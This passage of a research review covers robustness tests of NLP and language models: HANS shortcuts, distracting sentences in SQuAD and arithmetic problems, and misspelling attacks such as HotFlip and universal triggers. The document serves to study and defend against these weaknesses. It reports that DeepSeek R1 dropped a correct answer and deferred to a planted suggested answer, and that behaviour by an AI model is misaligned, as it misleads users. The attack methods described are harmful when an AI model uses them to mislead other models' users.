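McCoy and colleagues had good reason to suspect that models use these shortcuts, because all three work well on MultiNLI. In its training set, the overlap rule is right for 2,158 pairs and wrong for 261, which makes it right for 89 percent of the pairs it applies to. The subsequence rule is right for 1,274 pairs and wrong for 72, and the constituent rule is right for 1,004 and wrong for 58. Even the 261 exceptions are weak evidence against the overlap rule. In 133 of them, the premise contains a negation that the hypothesis lacks, as in "I don't care" and "I care", so a model could keep the rule and learn a single exception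 for negation.

For each shortcut, McCoy and colleagues wrote five templates where the shortcut gives the right answer and five where it gives the wrong one. One template is "The [noun] [preposition] the [noun] [verb]". They generated 1,000 examples from each template, or 10,000 per shortcut and 30,000 in all. They chose nouns and verbs that combine sensibly in any order, so that a model could not reject a hypothesis for being implausible (as it could with "The book read the student"). Some examples depend on the grammar of a particular verb. "The doctor believed the lawyer saw the officer" does not entail "The doctor believed the lawyer", but a model can only learn this if it has seen "believed" followed by a clause. They therefore used only verbs that occur at least 50 times in each required pattern in the MultiNLI training set.

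HANS has only two labels, "entailment" and "non-entailment", so guessing would be right half the time. McCoy and colleagues tested four models trained on MultiNLI. The Decomposable Attention model ignores word order, ESIM reads each sentence as a sequence, and SPINN combines words according to a grammatical parse. The fourth was BERT. Their accuracies, in percent:

| Model | MultiNLI | HANS, shortcut right | HANS, overlap wrong | HANS, subsequence wrong | HANS, constituent wrong |
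|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decomposable Attention | 72 | 97–100 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| ESIM | 77 | 98–100 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| SPINN | 67 | 93–96 | 2 | 6 | 11 |
| BERT | 84 | 95–99 | 16 | 4 | 16 |

A model that answered these sentences at random would score near 50 percent whether the shortcut was right or wrong. Using the shortcut would produce scores close to 100 percent when it was right and close to zero when it was wrong, so this pattern is much stronger evidence than a general drop in accuracy. The Decomposable Attention model had almost no way to avoid this pattern on the overlap examples, because it represents a sentence and its reversal identically, but the other three models do receive the word order.

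BERT averaged 16 percent on the overlap examples, but its results differed widely between templates. It reached 39 percent on sentences with "and", where "The actor and the doctor saw the artist" does not entail "The actor saw the doctor". It scored zero on subject-object swaps, such as "The senators mentioned the artist" and "The artist mentioned the senators". The average also varies between training runs. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (Min, McCoy and colleagues, 2020) reports 28 percent for 100 runs of BERT, and *UNMASK* (2026) reports 9.5 percent. HANS has since been applied to larger models, including Llama 2 in *Does Training on Synthetic Data Make Models Less Robust?* (2025).

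Three linguists who had not seen HANS before averaged 97 percent on it, but 95 crowd workers averaged only 76 percent, even after McCoy and colleagues had excluded another 105 for failing very easy control questions. Some of the sentences are hard to parse, such as "The senators paid in the office danced", which means that the senators who were paid in the office danced. But the crowd workers were about equally accurate when the right answer was "entailment" (75 percent) and when it was not (77 percent), so they were probably not using the shortcuts that HANS targets.

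### Whether the data or the model is at fault

The models could have failed HANS because they cannot represent the relevant grammar, or because MultiNLI has too few examples that require it. To find out, McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 new examples from the HANS templates to the MultiNLI training set, which made it about 8 percent larger, and retrained the models. BERT and ESIM then scored about 100 percent on every part of HANS, and SPINN scored at least 90 percent. The Decomposable Attention model still scored only 26 percent on the overlap examples that require word order. BERT's accuracy on MultiNLI barely changed, from 84.1 to 84.4 percent.

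This suggests that the training data largely caused the failures, at least for the models that can use word order. But the models could also have memorized the templates. To check, McCoy and colleagues withheld six of the 30 example types at a time from the added data and tested the models on those six. BERT scored 100 percent on subject-object swaps it had not been trained on, and 97 percent on reversals like "The judge behind the manager saw the doctors" paired with "The doctors saw the manager".

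The results for passive sentences were very different. When the added data contained only passives that entail their hypotheses, BERT got every non-entailing passive wrong. When it contained only non-entailing passives, BERT got every entailing one wrong, although it had scored 100 percent on these before retraining. Apparently it had learned another shortcut, giving all passives the same answer.

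The retraining also helped somewhat on a separate challenge set about comparisons, such as whether a cat is nastier than a dog. BERT's accuracy on the non-entailed pairs rose from 28 to 73 percent for short sentences, but only from 26 to 33 percent for long ones. McCoy and colleagues suspect that length mattered because most HANS sentences are short.

Min and colleagues tested the two explanations more directly. If BERT already represents subjects and objects but has not learned that they matter for NLI, a few examples of one construction should improve its performance on others. They swapped the subject and object in MultiNLI sentences, turning "This small collection contains 16 El Grecos" into "16 El Grecos contain this small collection", and labeled each pair of original and swapped sentences "neutral". Adding 405 of these pairs to the training data was enough for a perfect score on HANS's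 subject-object swaps. With 1,215, accuracy on all overlap examples where the shortcut fails rose from 28 to 73 percent. Accuracy on sentences with relative clauses rose from 33 to 83 percent, even though the added pairs did not target them. Shuffling the words at random did not help, so BERT seems to have needed examples informative about grammar.

I think this is good evidence that BERT had much of the required knowledge but was not using it. But accuracy on the non-entailing passives was still only 13 percent, so BERT may have lacked the knowledge needed for those.

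### Training on a few challenge examples

In *Inoculation by Fine-Tuning*, Liu, Schwartz and Smith (2019) describe a test that takes little work and applies to any challenge set. They continue training a model on a small number of challenge examples, then score it on new challenge examples and on the original test set. If the model now does well on both, they conclude that the original training data lacked examples of this kind. If neither score changes, they conclude that the model has a more basic weakness. If the score on the original test set falls, the two datasets probably conflict, for instance because one contains an artifact.

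They applied the method to five of the stress tests and saw all three outcomes. After training on 100 examples, ESIM recovered over 90 percent of the accuracy it had lost on the "and true is true" and "and false is not true" hypotheses, and it did as well as before on MultiNLI. Training on misspellings or lengthened premises made little difference. On the number test, ESIM recovered all its lost accuracy after training on 100 examples, but its accuracy on MultiNLI fell substantially.

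Liu and colleagues doubted that a network could learn to reason about quantities from so few examples, so they examined the number test. They found that three simple rules were enough to score over 80 percent on it, even though it was built to expose shortcuts. For example, 35 percent of its hypotheses contain "more than" or "less than", and 95 percent of those are labeled "neutral".

Success after this kind of training can be ambiguous even when the challenge set has no such obvious flaw. In *Diversify Your Datasets*, Rozen, Shwartz and colleagues (2019) generated examples about numbers, such as one in which a marriage that lasted "more than 7 years" also lasted "more than 2 years". BERT seemed to learn the task after about 10,000 of them, which on Liu and colleagues' reading would point to a gap in MultiNLI. Rozen and colleagues then trained BERT on numbers from 30 to 49 and tested it on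 other ranges. Even after 20,000 training examples, its accuracy on those ranges stayed below 70 percent, though it did substantially better on new examples within the training range. They suggest that BERT had mostly memorized which numbers are larger than which.

Naik and colleagues had found a similar result on a smaller scale. They retrained a simple network on examples with "and false is not true" added, and it scored 68.9 percent on that stress test, close to its ordinary accuracy. When they changed the added phrase to "green is not red", its score fell to 49 percent. A model can therefore pass a challenge set without having the skill the set is meant to test, particularly if it has trained on similar examples.

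A model may also fail a test because of gaps in its training data. Geiger, Karttunen and colleagues (2019) argue in *Posing Fair Generalization Tasks for Natural Language Inference* that a test is fair only if the training data contains enough information to work out the answers. For example, to learn what "not" and "if ... then" do to the truth of a sentence, a model need not see every sentence, but it must see "not" applied to both a true and a false statement, and "if ... then" applied to all four combinations of true and false. If one combination is missing, the intended rule is only one of several that fit the training data equally well.

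MultiNLI offers no such guarantee for the constructions in HANS, so a low HANS score does not by itself show that a model is bad at learning. But Geiger and colleagues built artificial NLI datasets that meet their standard, and ordinary neural networks still failed on them. Only networks designed to process the premise and hypothesis together, phrase by phrase, did well, and even they made mistakes. The networks tested were not pretrained models like BERT, but the result is a reason not to attribute every failure to missing data.

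### How often the failure occurs

HANS has equal numbers of examples where the shortcut works and where it fails. Such a set can show that a model makes a certain kind of mistake, but it can't measure how often the mistake will occur in use. In the MultiNLI training set, only 261 of 392,702 pairs, or about 0.07 percent, go against the overlap rule. A model could get all such pairs wrong and lose almost no accuracy on the MultiNLI test set. This is consistent with the small change in BERT's MultiNLI score when retraining greatly improved its HANS score.

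Isabelle and colleagues consider random samples of real text necessary for predicting performance on new text, so they recommend challenge sets as a supplement. The relevant sample depends on the application, though. Crowd workers rarely write hypotheses that reverse the subject and object, but a program that compares witness statements would need to notice when two people disagree about who hit whom.

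## Distracting text added to the input

HANS and similar challenge sets consist of new sentences. Jia and Liang instead kept existing SQuAD questions and added one sentence to the end of each paragraph. In their notation, an example (p, q, a) of a paragraph, question and answer becomes (p + s, q, a), where s is the added sentence. The recorded answer stays correct as long as s does not contradict it. Most edits to a sentence change its meaning, but this method avoids that problem by leaving the original paragraph unchanged.

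### Building the sentence

Their main method, AddSent, produces a sentence that resembles the question but answers a different one. It has four steps, shown here for the question "What ABC division handles domestic television distribution?"

1. A program changes what the question asks. It replaces nouns and adjectives with antonyms, and names and numbers with words that occur in similar contexts. "ABC" becomes "NBC" and "domestic" becomes "foreign".
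2. The program looks up a fake answer of the same type as the real one in a list covering 26 types. Here it is "Central Park".
3. About 50 handwritten rules combine the altered question and the fake answer into a statement: "The NBC division of Central Park handles foreign television distribution."
4. Five crowd workers each correct the grammar, and three others reject any version that is still ungrammatical or that contradicts the right answer.

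AddSent then tries every approved version on the model and keeps the one that leads to the worst answer. A variant called AddOneSent picks an approved version at random, so it needs no access to the model.

AddAny adds text that need not be grammatical. It starts with ten random common words and goes through the positions one at a time. At each position, it tries 20 other common words and every word of the question, then keeps the word that most lowers the expected F1 score, computed from the model's probabilities. The result is gibberish containing many of the question's words. AddCommon runs the same search using only common words.

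### Results on SQuAD

Jia and Liang developed these methods on four neural models and then tried the two sentence-based ones on twelve more systems. Average F1 scores on 1,000 questions:

| | Original | AddSent | AddOneSent | AddAny | AddCommon |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four main models | 75.7 | 31.3 | 43.4 | 6.7 | 46.1 |
| All sixteen models | 75.4 | 36.4 | 46.6 | – | – |
| People | 92.6 | 79.5 | 89.2 | – | – |

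The human score on AddSent looks worryingly low because it is the worst result over up to five versions of each question, and people who answer five times will sometimes make mistakes. AddOneSent is the fairer comparison. Human scores fell by 3.4 points on it, while the sixteen models' scores fell by almost 29.

The errors point to overstability. When one of the four main models went from a right answer to a wrong one under AddSent, the new answer came from the added sentence 96.6 percent of the time, compared with 27.3 percent for people. The models treated a statement about NBC's foreign distribution as an answer to a question about ABC's domestic distribution, apparently because most of the words matched. They also did better on short questions, where changing one word leaves little overlap between the question and the added sentence. Questions of eight words or fewer made up 32.7 percent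 of one model's successes and 11.8 percent of its failures.

AddAny lowers scores more than AddSent, but it seems to do so by exploiting quirks of the particular model it targets. Its word sequences cut the targeted model's F1 to 7.6, but a second model still scored 60.9 on them. AddSent sentences chosen against the first model lowered the second model's F1 to 39.1, which is stronger evidence of a weakness that the models share.

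The test is valid only if the added sentences leave the correct answer unchanged, so Jia and Liang read 100 of the cases in which AddSent had fooled a model. In one, the added sentence could pass as an answer because the program had replaced "Muslim" with "Islamic". Seven others had small grammatical errors. Jia and Liang also read 100 AddAny cases and found no contradictions.

### Training on the distractors

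One remedy is to train on such sentences. Jia and Liang ran the first three steps of AddSent on the whole training set and trained one of the models, BiDAF, on both the original and altered examples. Its F1 on AddSent rose from 34.8 to 70.4, and its score on ordinary questions hardly changed.

They then altered the adversary slightly, using different fake answers (for people, "Charles Babbage" instead of "Jeff Dean") and putting the distracting sentence at the start of the paragraph. The retrained model scored 39.2, barely better than the 34.3 scored by a model trained without distractors. The retrained model had probably learned to ignore the last sentence and to reject a few names from its training data. Naik and colleagues' network had the same problem, as it handled "and false is not true" but not "green is not red".

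### Irrelevant sentences in arithmetic problems

Shi, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context*, took 100 school arithmetic problems from the GSM8K collection that language models could already solve and inserted one irrelevant sentence before the question in each. For example, they added a sentence about the age of Claire's father to a problem about the ages of Jessica and Claire. They checked by hand that the added sentences did not affect the solutions.

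OpenAI's Codex, prompted with one worked example, solved 95 percent of the original problems and 72.4 percent of the versions with an added sentence. It solved 63.1 percent when the sentence was on the problem's topic and 80.7 percent when it was unrelated, such as a remark about somebody's shoe size. It solved only six of the 100 problems in every altered version. That measure is very strict, because each problem had about 40 versions, and a model with an independent 95 percent chance on each would get all 40 right only 13 percent of the time.

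Telling Codex that it could ignore irrelevant information raised its accuracy from 72.4 to 77.8 percent. Sampling 20 solutions and taking the most common answer raised it to 88.1 percent, which means that many of the errors were not consistent misreadings of the problem.

### GSM-Symbolic

Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues (2024) ran two tests in *GSM-Symbolic* that people often confuse. For the first, they turned 100 GSM8K problems into templates and generated 50 versions of each with new names and numbers. Most of the 25 models scored lower on these than on the originals. For the second, GSM-NoOp, they also added a clause that sounds relevant but doesn't affect the answer. In one problem, Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". The answer is 190, but two models subtracted the five small kiwis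 and answered 185.

The irrelevant clauses did far more damage than is usual for new numbers. Some of the accuracies, in percent:

| Model | New names and numbers | Irrelevant clause added |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-3-mini | 80.7 | 18.0 |
| Llama 3 8B (instruct) | 74.6 | 18.6 |
| GPT-4o | 94.9 | 63.1 |
| o1-mini | 94.5 | 66.0 |
| o1-preview | 92.7 | 77.4 |

Mirzadeh and colleagues concluded that the models were matching patterns from their training data and not reasoning logically.

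#### The statistical objections

Ivanova, Ilievski and Konstantinov (2025), in *Towards more rigorous evaluations of language models*, objected that the first test has only 100 original questions. If a model has the same chance of getting each question right, a score of 88 percent on 100 questions has a margin of error of about six points. By their calculation, three of the 25 models did significantly worse on the new versions, one did significantly better, and the other 21 showed no significant difference. They also noticed that the published template draws a total of 100 to 500 toys, up from 62 in the original problem, which makes arithmetic errors more likely.

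Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran 20 of the open models and allowed for the similar difficulty of versions from the same template. Eight models showed a significant change, but four of those changes were no longer significant once the analysis accounted for the size of the numbers.

In a later version of their paper, Mirzadeh and colleagues reply that a fixed chance of success is the wrong model of reasoning. They argue that someone who understands a problem should solve it again when only the names differ, so any variation is a bad sign. This argument is somewhat convincing for changed names but less so for changed numbers, since people who understand a problem still make arithmetic mistakes. Mirzadeh and colleagues accept that their results are not significant under their critics' assumptions.

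None of this rescues the models on GSM-NoOp, where Ivanova and colleagues found all 25 significantly worse.

#### Whether the clauses are irrelevant

A different objection does apply to GSM-NoOp, which is that a reader told that five kiwis were small may suspect that the number matters. *Revisiting GSM-Symbolic* (2026) describes a test of this in March 2026. Apple, where most of the original team worked, had not released the GSM-NoOp problems, so the experimenters had Claude Opus 4.6 write 945 new clauses and GPT-5.5 judge whether each was irrelevant. Only 117 passed. For example, a clause saying that four of the boys were siblings of some of the girls passed, but one that gave last month's sale price alongside the current price failed.

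With all 945 clauses, accuracy fell about as much as it did originally. With the 117, the three models tested (GPT-4o, Claude Opus 4.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5) lost between zero and two points, which is within the margin of error. The experimenters used the version of GPT-4o available in 2024, when Mirzadeh and colleagues saw it lose over 30 points, so improvements to the model can't explain the smaller loss. Ambiguous clauses probably account for much of the original drop.

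This argument has a weakness, because the judge was itself a language model and may have rejected exactly those clauses that tend to mislead language models. Human judges would be a better check, and human scores would be better still. Ambiguity also doesn't account for every published error. o1-preview was asked what Liam should pay "now" for school supplies, given that prices were 10 percent lower last year, and it calculated last year's bill instead.

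### Sentences that fit any problem

Reasoning models write long solutions, which might give them more chances to discard irrelevant text. In *Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM*, Rajeev, Ramamurthy and colleagues (2025) looked for sentences that would mislead such models when added to any mathematics problem. In each of up to 20 rounds, one language model proposed an addition to a problem, a cheaper non-reasoning model (DeepSeek V3) tried to solve the altered problem, and a third model checked the answer. Some of the additions that misled DeepSeek V3 also misled the reasoning model DeepSeek R1. The researchers took three of these that did not depend on the problem: advice about saving money, the remark that cats sleep for most of their lives, and the question "Could the answer possibly be around 175?"

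"Cats Confuse Reasoning LLM" tests the effect of adding three distracting sentences to problems: a suggested answer, advice about saving money, and a remark about cats. It reports that they tripled R1's error rate on 225 problems, from 1.5 to 4.5 percent. But the higher figure includes every problem that R1 got wrong with at least one of the three sentences. A model with a 1.5 percent chance of error on each independent attempt would fail at least once in three attempts 4.4 percent of the time, so much of the tripling could come from the way failures were counted. The results for single sentences are more informative. The suggested answer doubled R1's error rate, and the savings advice multiplied it by 1.7. The sentence about cats had no effect on R1 and raised a smaller model's error rate by about a quarter, although the paper's abstract says that it more than doubles the chance of a wrong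 answer.

The suggested answer is also somewhat relevant to the problem. On one geometry problem, R1 found the correct length, 61, without the hint. With the hint, it ran into difficulties, noted the suggested value of around 175, and gave that as its answer. This looks more like deference to the questioner than distraction. R1 also used 16,420 tokens (words or pieces of words) with the hint, compared with 2,346 without it. Across the 225 problems, about one in six of R1's answers was more than twice as long as its answer to the unaltered problem.

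Distracting sentences more closely related to the problem still do more harm, at least to smaller models. *DAGGER* (2026) reports that reasoning models lost 14 to 20 points on arithmetic problems in Bangla when the problems contained distractors. Sentences about people or things related to the problem's main subject caused the most errors, much as Shi and colleagues had found in English.

### Distractors that look like evidence

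Language models now often work with retrieved documents, search results and long conversations, in which much of the text is irrelevant. Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in the Noise*, added three kinds of text to 11 existing benchmarks: a random document, an unrelated chat, or a passage that a language model had written to resemble useful material for that question. Here are the accuracies of Gemini-2.5-Pro, a reasoning model from 2025, on four of them:

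| Added text | AIME25 (competition mathematics) | GPQA (graduate-level science) | MultihopRAG (several documents) | Musique (several documents) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.7 | 84.4 | 84.0 | 87.3 |
| Random document | 81.3 | 72.0 | 81.0 | 85.0 |
| Unrelated chat | 83.3 | 72.0 | 82.8 | 84.9 |
| Look-alike passage | 83.2 | 69.8 | 33.0 | 37.4 |

On competition mathematics the loss is small, one or two of AIME25's 30 problems. On questions that require combining several documents, random text does little harm, but look-alike passages cut accuracy by more than half. These passages are the closest modern counterpart to AddSent, and their effect is about as large as AddSent's was in 2017. However, a passage written to resemble evidence may support a rival answer, so a careful person might also choose wrongly. Human scores on the same inputs, like those Jia and Liang collected, would show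 how much of the drop is due to the model.

Lee and colleagues found that the models' accuracy with distractors fell as their written reasoning grew longer, though harder questions may cause both the longer reasoning and the lower accuracy. Giving the models tools such as a retriever and a calculator improved results on clean inputs but worsened results on noisy ones, because mistakes from one step carried over into the next.

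Training helped more than instructions did. Lee and colleagues trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, with a reward for identifying the useful information in its reasoning as well as for answering correctly. Its average score with random documents rose from 35.7 to 55.5, compared with 38.1 when they rewarded only correct answers. With look-alike passages, the combined reward raised the score from 24.6 to 33.4. But the training data contained the same three kinds of distractor as the test, so these gains could be as narrow as BiDAF's. *How Is LLM Reasoning Distracted by Irrelevant Context?* (Yang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) offers some evidence that training can have broader benefits. On synthetic arithmetic problems, training with strong distractors also improved accuracy on problems unlike those in the training data.

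## Misspellings and other character changes

A misspelling usually doesn't change a sentence's meaning, so a tester can misspell words in an existing test set and keep the recorded answers. Such a test checks for oversensitivity, whereas Jia and Liang's added sentences exposed overstability.

### Translating misspelled text

*Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017) tests how neural systems translate French, German and Czech transcripts of TED talks into English when the transcripts contain misspellings. All three systems have some access to spelling: char2char reads and writes single characters, Nematus splits words into frequent pieces, and charCNN builds a representation of each word from short sequences of its characters. This access might help them cope with typos, because a misspelled word still shares most of its letters with the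 correct one.

Belinkov and Bisk used four kinds of synthetic noise:

- swapping two neighboring letters inside a word ("noise" becomes "nosie")
- scrambling all letters except the first and last ("nisoe")
- scrambling all letters ("iones")
- replacing one letter with a neighbor on the keyboard ("noide")

They also collected natural errors from records of corrections, namely Wikipedia revisions for French and German and language learners' essays for German and Czech. Wherever a word in the test text had a recorded misspelling, they substituted it, which altered 40 to 51 percent of the words. The results for German, in BLEU, the automatic translation score:

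| System | Clean text | Neighboring letters swapped | All letters scrambled | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| charCNN | 34.8 | 9.3 | 1.0 | 6.4 | 14.0 |
| char2char | 30.0 | 5.7 | 0.3 | 3.0 | 12.7 |
| Nematus | 34.2 | 3.4 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 10.7 |

These error rates are far higher than in ordinary writing, since the keyboard noise puts a typo in every word. Lower rates also reduce translation quality. *Training on Synthetic Noise Improves Robustness to Natural Noise in Machine Translation* (Karpukhin, Levy and colleagues, 2019) tested a newer type of network on text with natural errors inserted at several rates. The network's German score fell from 34.2 to 32.7 when 2.4 percent of the words had errors, and to 27.9 when 9.7 percent did.

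Correcting the text first helped only partly. Belinkov and Bisk ran text with natural errors through Google's spell checker, accepted its first suggestion each time, and then translated the result with Google Translate. The German score rose from 18.6 to 25.0, still well below the 38.7 for clean text. The Czech score fell slightly, probably because the checker often suggested many inflected forms of a word and the first was wrong.

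### Training on misspelled text

Belinkov and Bisk then trained charCNN on misspelled text. BLEU scores for French:

| Training text | Clean test | All letters scrambled | Keyboard typos | Natural errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 42.5 | 1.7 | 8.3 | 17.4 |
| Scrambled | 39.5 | 39.7 | 3.1 | 16.6 |
| Keyboard typos | 38.5 | 1.1 | 38.9 | 16.9 |
| Natural errors | 28.8 | 1.0 | 6.6 | 36.0 |
| Mix of these three | 37.0 | 36.6 | 35.3 | 31.8 |

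Training on one kind of noise protected the system against that kind and hardly any other. Training on scrambled words made it worse at handling keyboard typos. Training on the mix of noise types worked on every type in the test, but only because the mix included them all. The good scores on natural errors may also be partly due to memorization, because the misspellings in the training and test texts came from the same list.

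Belinkov and Bisk examined about 40 German examples of natural errors to see why synthetic noise had not helped with such errors. About a third reflected how words sound, such as "Trozdem" for "Trotzdem", and another third omitted letters, which none of their synthetic noises does.

Karpukhin and colleagues trained a translation network on text with synthetic misspellings. They deleted a letter in 10 percent of words, inserted one in another 10 percent, substituted one in another 10 percent and swapped two letters in another 10 percent, leaving the rest unchanged. Although the network never saw natural errors in training, its score on the most heavily misspelled German text rose from 12.5 to 23.3, recovering half of the points lost to the errors. Scores rose from 11.5 to 19.4 for French and from 16.6 to 18.9 for Czech. Scores on clean text changed by less than one point.

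The two papers' findings are compatible. When Karpukhin and colleagues trained on only one kind of noise, substitutions lowered the German score by 0.5 points, while swaps raised it by 1.6 and deletions by 4.9. Leaving deletions out of the full mix lowered the score from 23.3 to 15.0. So synthetic noise can prepare a system for natural errors if it resembles them in the right respects.

The benefit depends heavily on how many errors the text contains. The gain was only 0.2 points when 2.4 percent of German words were misspelled. The training made no clear difference on Reddit posts. Karpukhin and colleagues suggest that such posts differ from edited text mostly in vocabulary and style, including abbreviations like the French "catho" for "catholique", which a few random letter changes do not imitate.

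### Searching for the worst change

Random typos may miss the few that do the most harm. *HotFlip* (Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues, 2017) gave testers who can see inside the model a fast way to find harmful changes. Like Goodfellow and colleagues' method for images, it uses the gradient of the model's error, or loss, J.

The model receives each character as a list of zeros with a single 1, whose place in the list identifies the letter. Replacing letter a with letter b changes one entry from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. The gradient gives the rate at which the loss changes with each entry, so the estimated rise in the loss is

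ΔJ ≈ ∂J/∂x⁽ᵇ⁾ − ∂J/∂x⁽ᵃ⁾,

where x⁽ᵃ⁾ and x⁽ᵇ⁾ are the entries for the two letters at that position.

Suppose a news classifier reads the word "mood", and the gradient at the last position is 0.2 for "d", 0.5 for "n" and 1.5 for "P". Changing "d" to "n" should raise the loss by about 0.3, and changing it to "P" by about 1.3. If the classifier gives the right category a probability of 57 percent, its loss is −ln 0.57 ≈ 0.56. The change to "P" would raise the loss to about 1.86, a probability of 16 percent.

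This is only a first-order estimate, which assumes that the loss keeps changing at the same rate even though replacing a letter is a large step. But running the network once forward and once backward gives the estimate for every possible replacement, whereas trying them all on a 200-character text with a 70-character alphabet would take 200 × 69 = 13,800 runs. To find several changes that work well together, HotFlip repeats the calculation after each change and keeps the ten most promising combinations.

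Ebrahimi and colleagues tested a character-based classifier that sorts news articles into four categories. In an article about the South African township of Soweto, changing "mood" to "mooP" changed the prediction from "World" (57 percent confidence) to "Science/Technology" (95 percent). When their attack, HotFlip, could change up to a tenth of the characters, it made the classifier mislabel more than 90 percent of the articles, each with at least 90 percent confidence. People's median accuracy fell from 87.5 percent on the original articles to 85.7 percent on the altered ones.

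Training on random character changes barely reduced the attack's success rate, from 98.2 to 95.6 percent. Training on changes chosen by HotFlip reduced it to 69.3 percent and slightly improved accuracy on clean text.

*Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) averaged the same kind of estimate over many inputs to find short phrases that push a model toward a chosen answer when added to almost any input. For NLI models trained on SNLI, one effective addition was the word "nobody", which Gururangan and colleagues had already identified as a clue to contradiction.

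### Recognizing the words first

Pruthi, Dhingra and Lipton (2019), in *Combating Adversarial Misspellings with Robust Word Recognition*, attacked sentiment classifiers by trying every allowed edit to a film review until one changed the classifier's answer, which requires no gradients. An edit could add, drop, swap or replace letters inside a longer word, but could not change its first or last letter. One edit per review lowered BERT's accuracy from 90.3 to 45.8 percent, although 48 of the 50 altered reviews that they checked still conveyed the original sentiment to readers.

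A simpler network with a fixed word list fell less, from 79.2 to 58.6 percent. It replaces most misspelled words with the same symbol for "unknown word". BERT splits each misspelling into a different series of word pieces, which gives an attacker many more inputs to try.

As a defense, Pruthi and colleagues put a second network in front of the classifier to guess the intended words. It reads each word as a first letter, a last letter and an unordered collection of the letters between them, and uses the rest of the sentence as context. Swapping two inner letters therefore has no effect. When this network does not recognize a word, it can either consult a recognizer with a larger vocabulary or substitute a neutral word such as "a". BERT's accuracy, in percent:

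| Defense | No edit | Worst single edit | Two edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.3 | 45.8 | 24.6 |
| Training on edits that fooled the model | 89.6 | 47.0 | 20.2 |
| Spell checker | 89.0 | 67.0 | 55.0 |
| Word recognition, larger vocabulary as backup | 89.3 | 73.0 | 67.5 |
| Word recognition, neutral word as backup | 88.3 | 75.0 | 68.0 |

The recognizer with the larger vocabulary gets fewer words wrong (6.9 percent instead of 10.6 percent) but protects BERT slightly less. Pruthi and colleagues explain this by sensitivity, their term for the number of different outputs an attacker can produce divided by the number of edits tried. Substituting the same neutral word for every unrecognized one leaves the attacker fewer options. But on a test of whether two sentences mean the same, this substitution also lowered BERT's accuracy on unaltered text from 89 to 84 percent, because it replaced correctly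 spelled names. Since Pruthi and colleagues trained the recognizer on the same four kinds of edit that the attacker used, it may do less well against other kinds.

### What each test says about use

A model's accuracy can be much lower under worst-case typos than under random ones. Suppose each review can be edited in 60 ways, and each edit has an independent 1 percent chance of changing a correct answer. A random typo then lowers accuracy by one point, but an attacker who can try all 60 edits will succeed on 1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 45 percent of the reviews. BERT's accuracy could therefore have fallen to 45.8 percent even if most single typos are harmless.

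Worst-case performance matters when somebody gains from a model's mistakes, as when a spammer misspells words to get past a filter. Even then, it can overstate the danger, because a real attacker may get only a few tries. For ordinary users, the average drop in performance is more relevant, and random noise estimates it well only if the generated typos resemble the users' own in kind and frequency. Errors collected from real writing are more realistic in kind, but Wikipedia editors and language learners make different mistakes from people typing on a phone, and the tester still has to choose how many errors to insert.

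### Current language models

Large language models translate misspelled text much better than the systems of 2017 did. *Typoglycemia under the Hood* (2025) cites a 2024 comparison in which GPT-4 was nearly as resilient as humans. Misspellings still reduce performance on other tasks, particularly for smaller models.

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors*, wrote a program that imitates typing errors on the keyboards of 12 languages. Its wrong keystrokes are mostly neighboring keys, and it swaps two letters only if different hands type them. They tested 18 open models. With about one typo for every ten words, the average score fell by 3.7 percent of its original value for the largest Gemma models and by 9.9 percent for the smallest. Scores fell little on NLI and much more on arithmetic problems.

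Zhao and colleagues also compared three sources of typos on one Gemma model. With four typos for every ten words, the model solved 26.0 percent of arithmetic problems when the typos were random, 36.2 percent when they came from Wikipedia corrections and 42.7 percent when they came from the keyboard program. The keyboard program's typos did the least damage in 12 of 15 comparisons, although Zhao and colleagues describe them as generally falling between the other two kinds. The main results may therefore understate the effect of real errors. However, some of the Wikipedia corrections replace one word with another rather than fixing a typo.

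In Japanese, the software that converts keystrokes into characters can make a typing error worse. Typing "sanak" instead of "sanka" (participation) produces unrelated characters followed by a stray "k". In *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors*, Mibayashi and Ohshima (2026) tested 11 models with up to 20 billion parameters on multiple-choice questions. Average accuracy fell from 60.9 percent to 56.2 percent with transposed keystrokes and to 54.2 percent with wrong ones. Choosing the wrong word among several that sound alike lowered accuracy by only 0.4 points. For example, a model correctly answered a question about game consoles in which "currently" had been replaced by a word that sounds the same, so that it read "as of 2024 original sin".

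In *LANTERN*, Kodavali and Singh (2026) found that typos in 10 to 50 percent of the question's words lowered open models' accuracy on MMLU but found no clear trend on GPQA. The models were small and probably close to guessing on GPQA's graduate-level science questions, which would leave little room for their accuracy to fall.

Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning*, included stronger models. They altered one character in 10 percent of the words of four benchmarks. Average accuracy, in percent:

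| Model | Clean | Neighboring key | Letters swapped |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4, reasoning off | 90.8 | 81.5 | 85.8 |
| GPT-5.4, reasoning on | 90.5 | 75.8 | 81.8 |
| GPT-4o | 87.8 | 79.8 | 81.8 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 86.9 | 73.2 | 70.2 |

Zhu and colleagues conclude that reasoning makes GPT-5.4 more fragile, but they tested the OpenAI models on only 100 questions per benchmark, so the difference between the two settings could be due to chance. The losses from misspellings are larger and appear in every model.

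Some of these losses do not reflect oversensitivity, because the misspelling changes the problem itself. Swapping two characters can turn "48" into "84", and a model that correctly solves the altered problem then gets no credit. Zhu and colleagues examined arithmetic problems that four open models had solved before the swaps. The models got 77 percent of them wrong when a swap affected a number and 33 percent when it did not. The 33 percent error rate is still high, but tests that alter numbers clearly exaggerate oversensitivity. For this reason, Zhao and colleagues' program does not change numbers.

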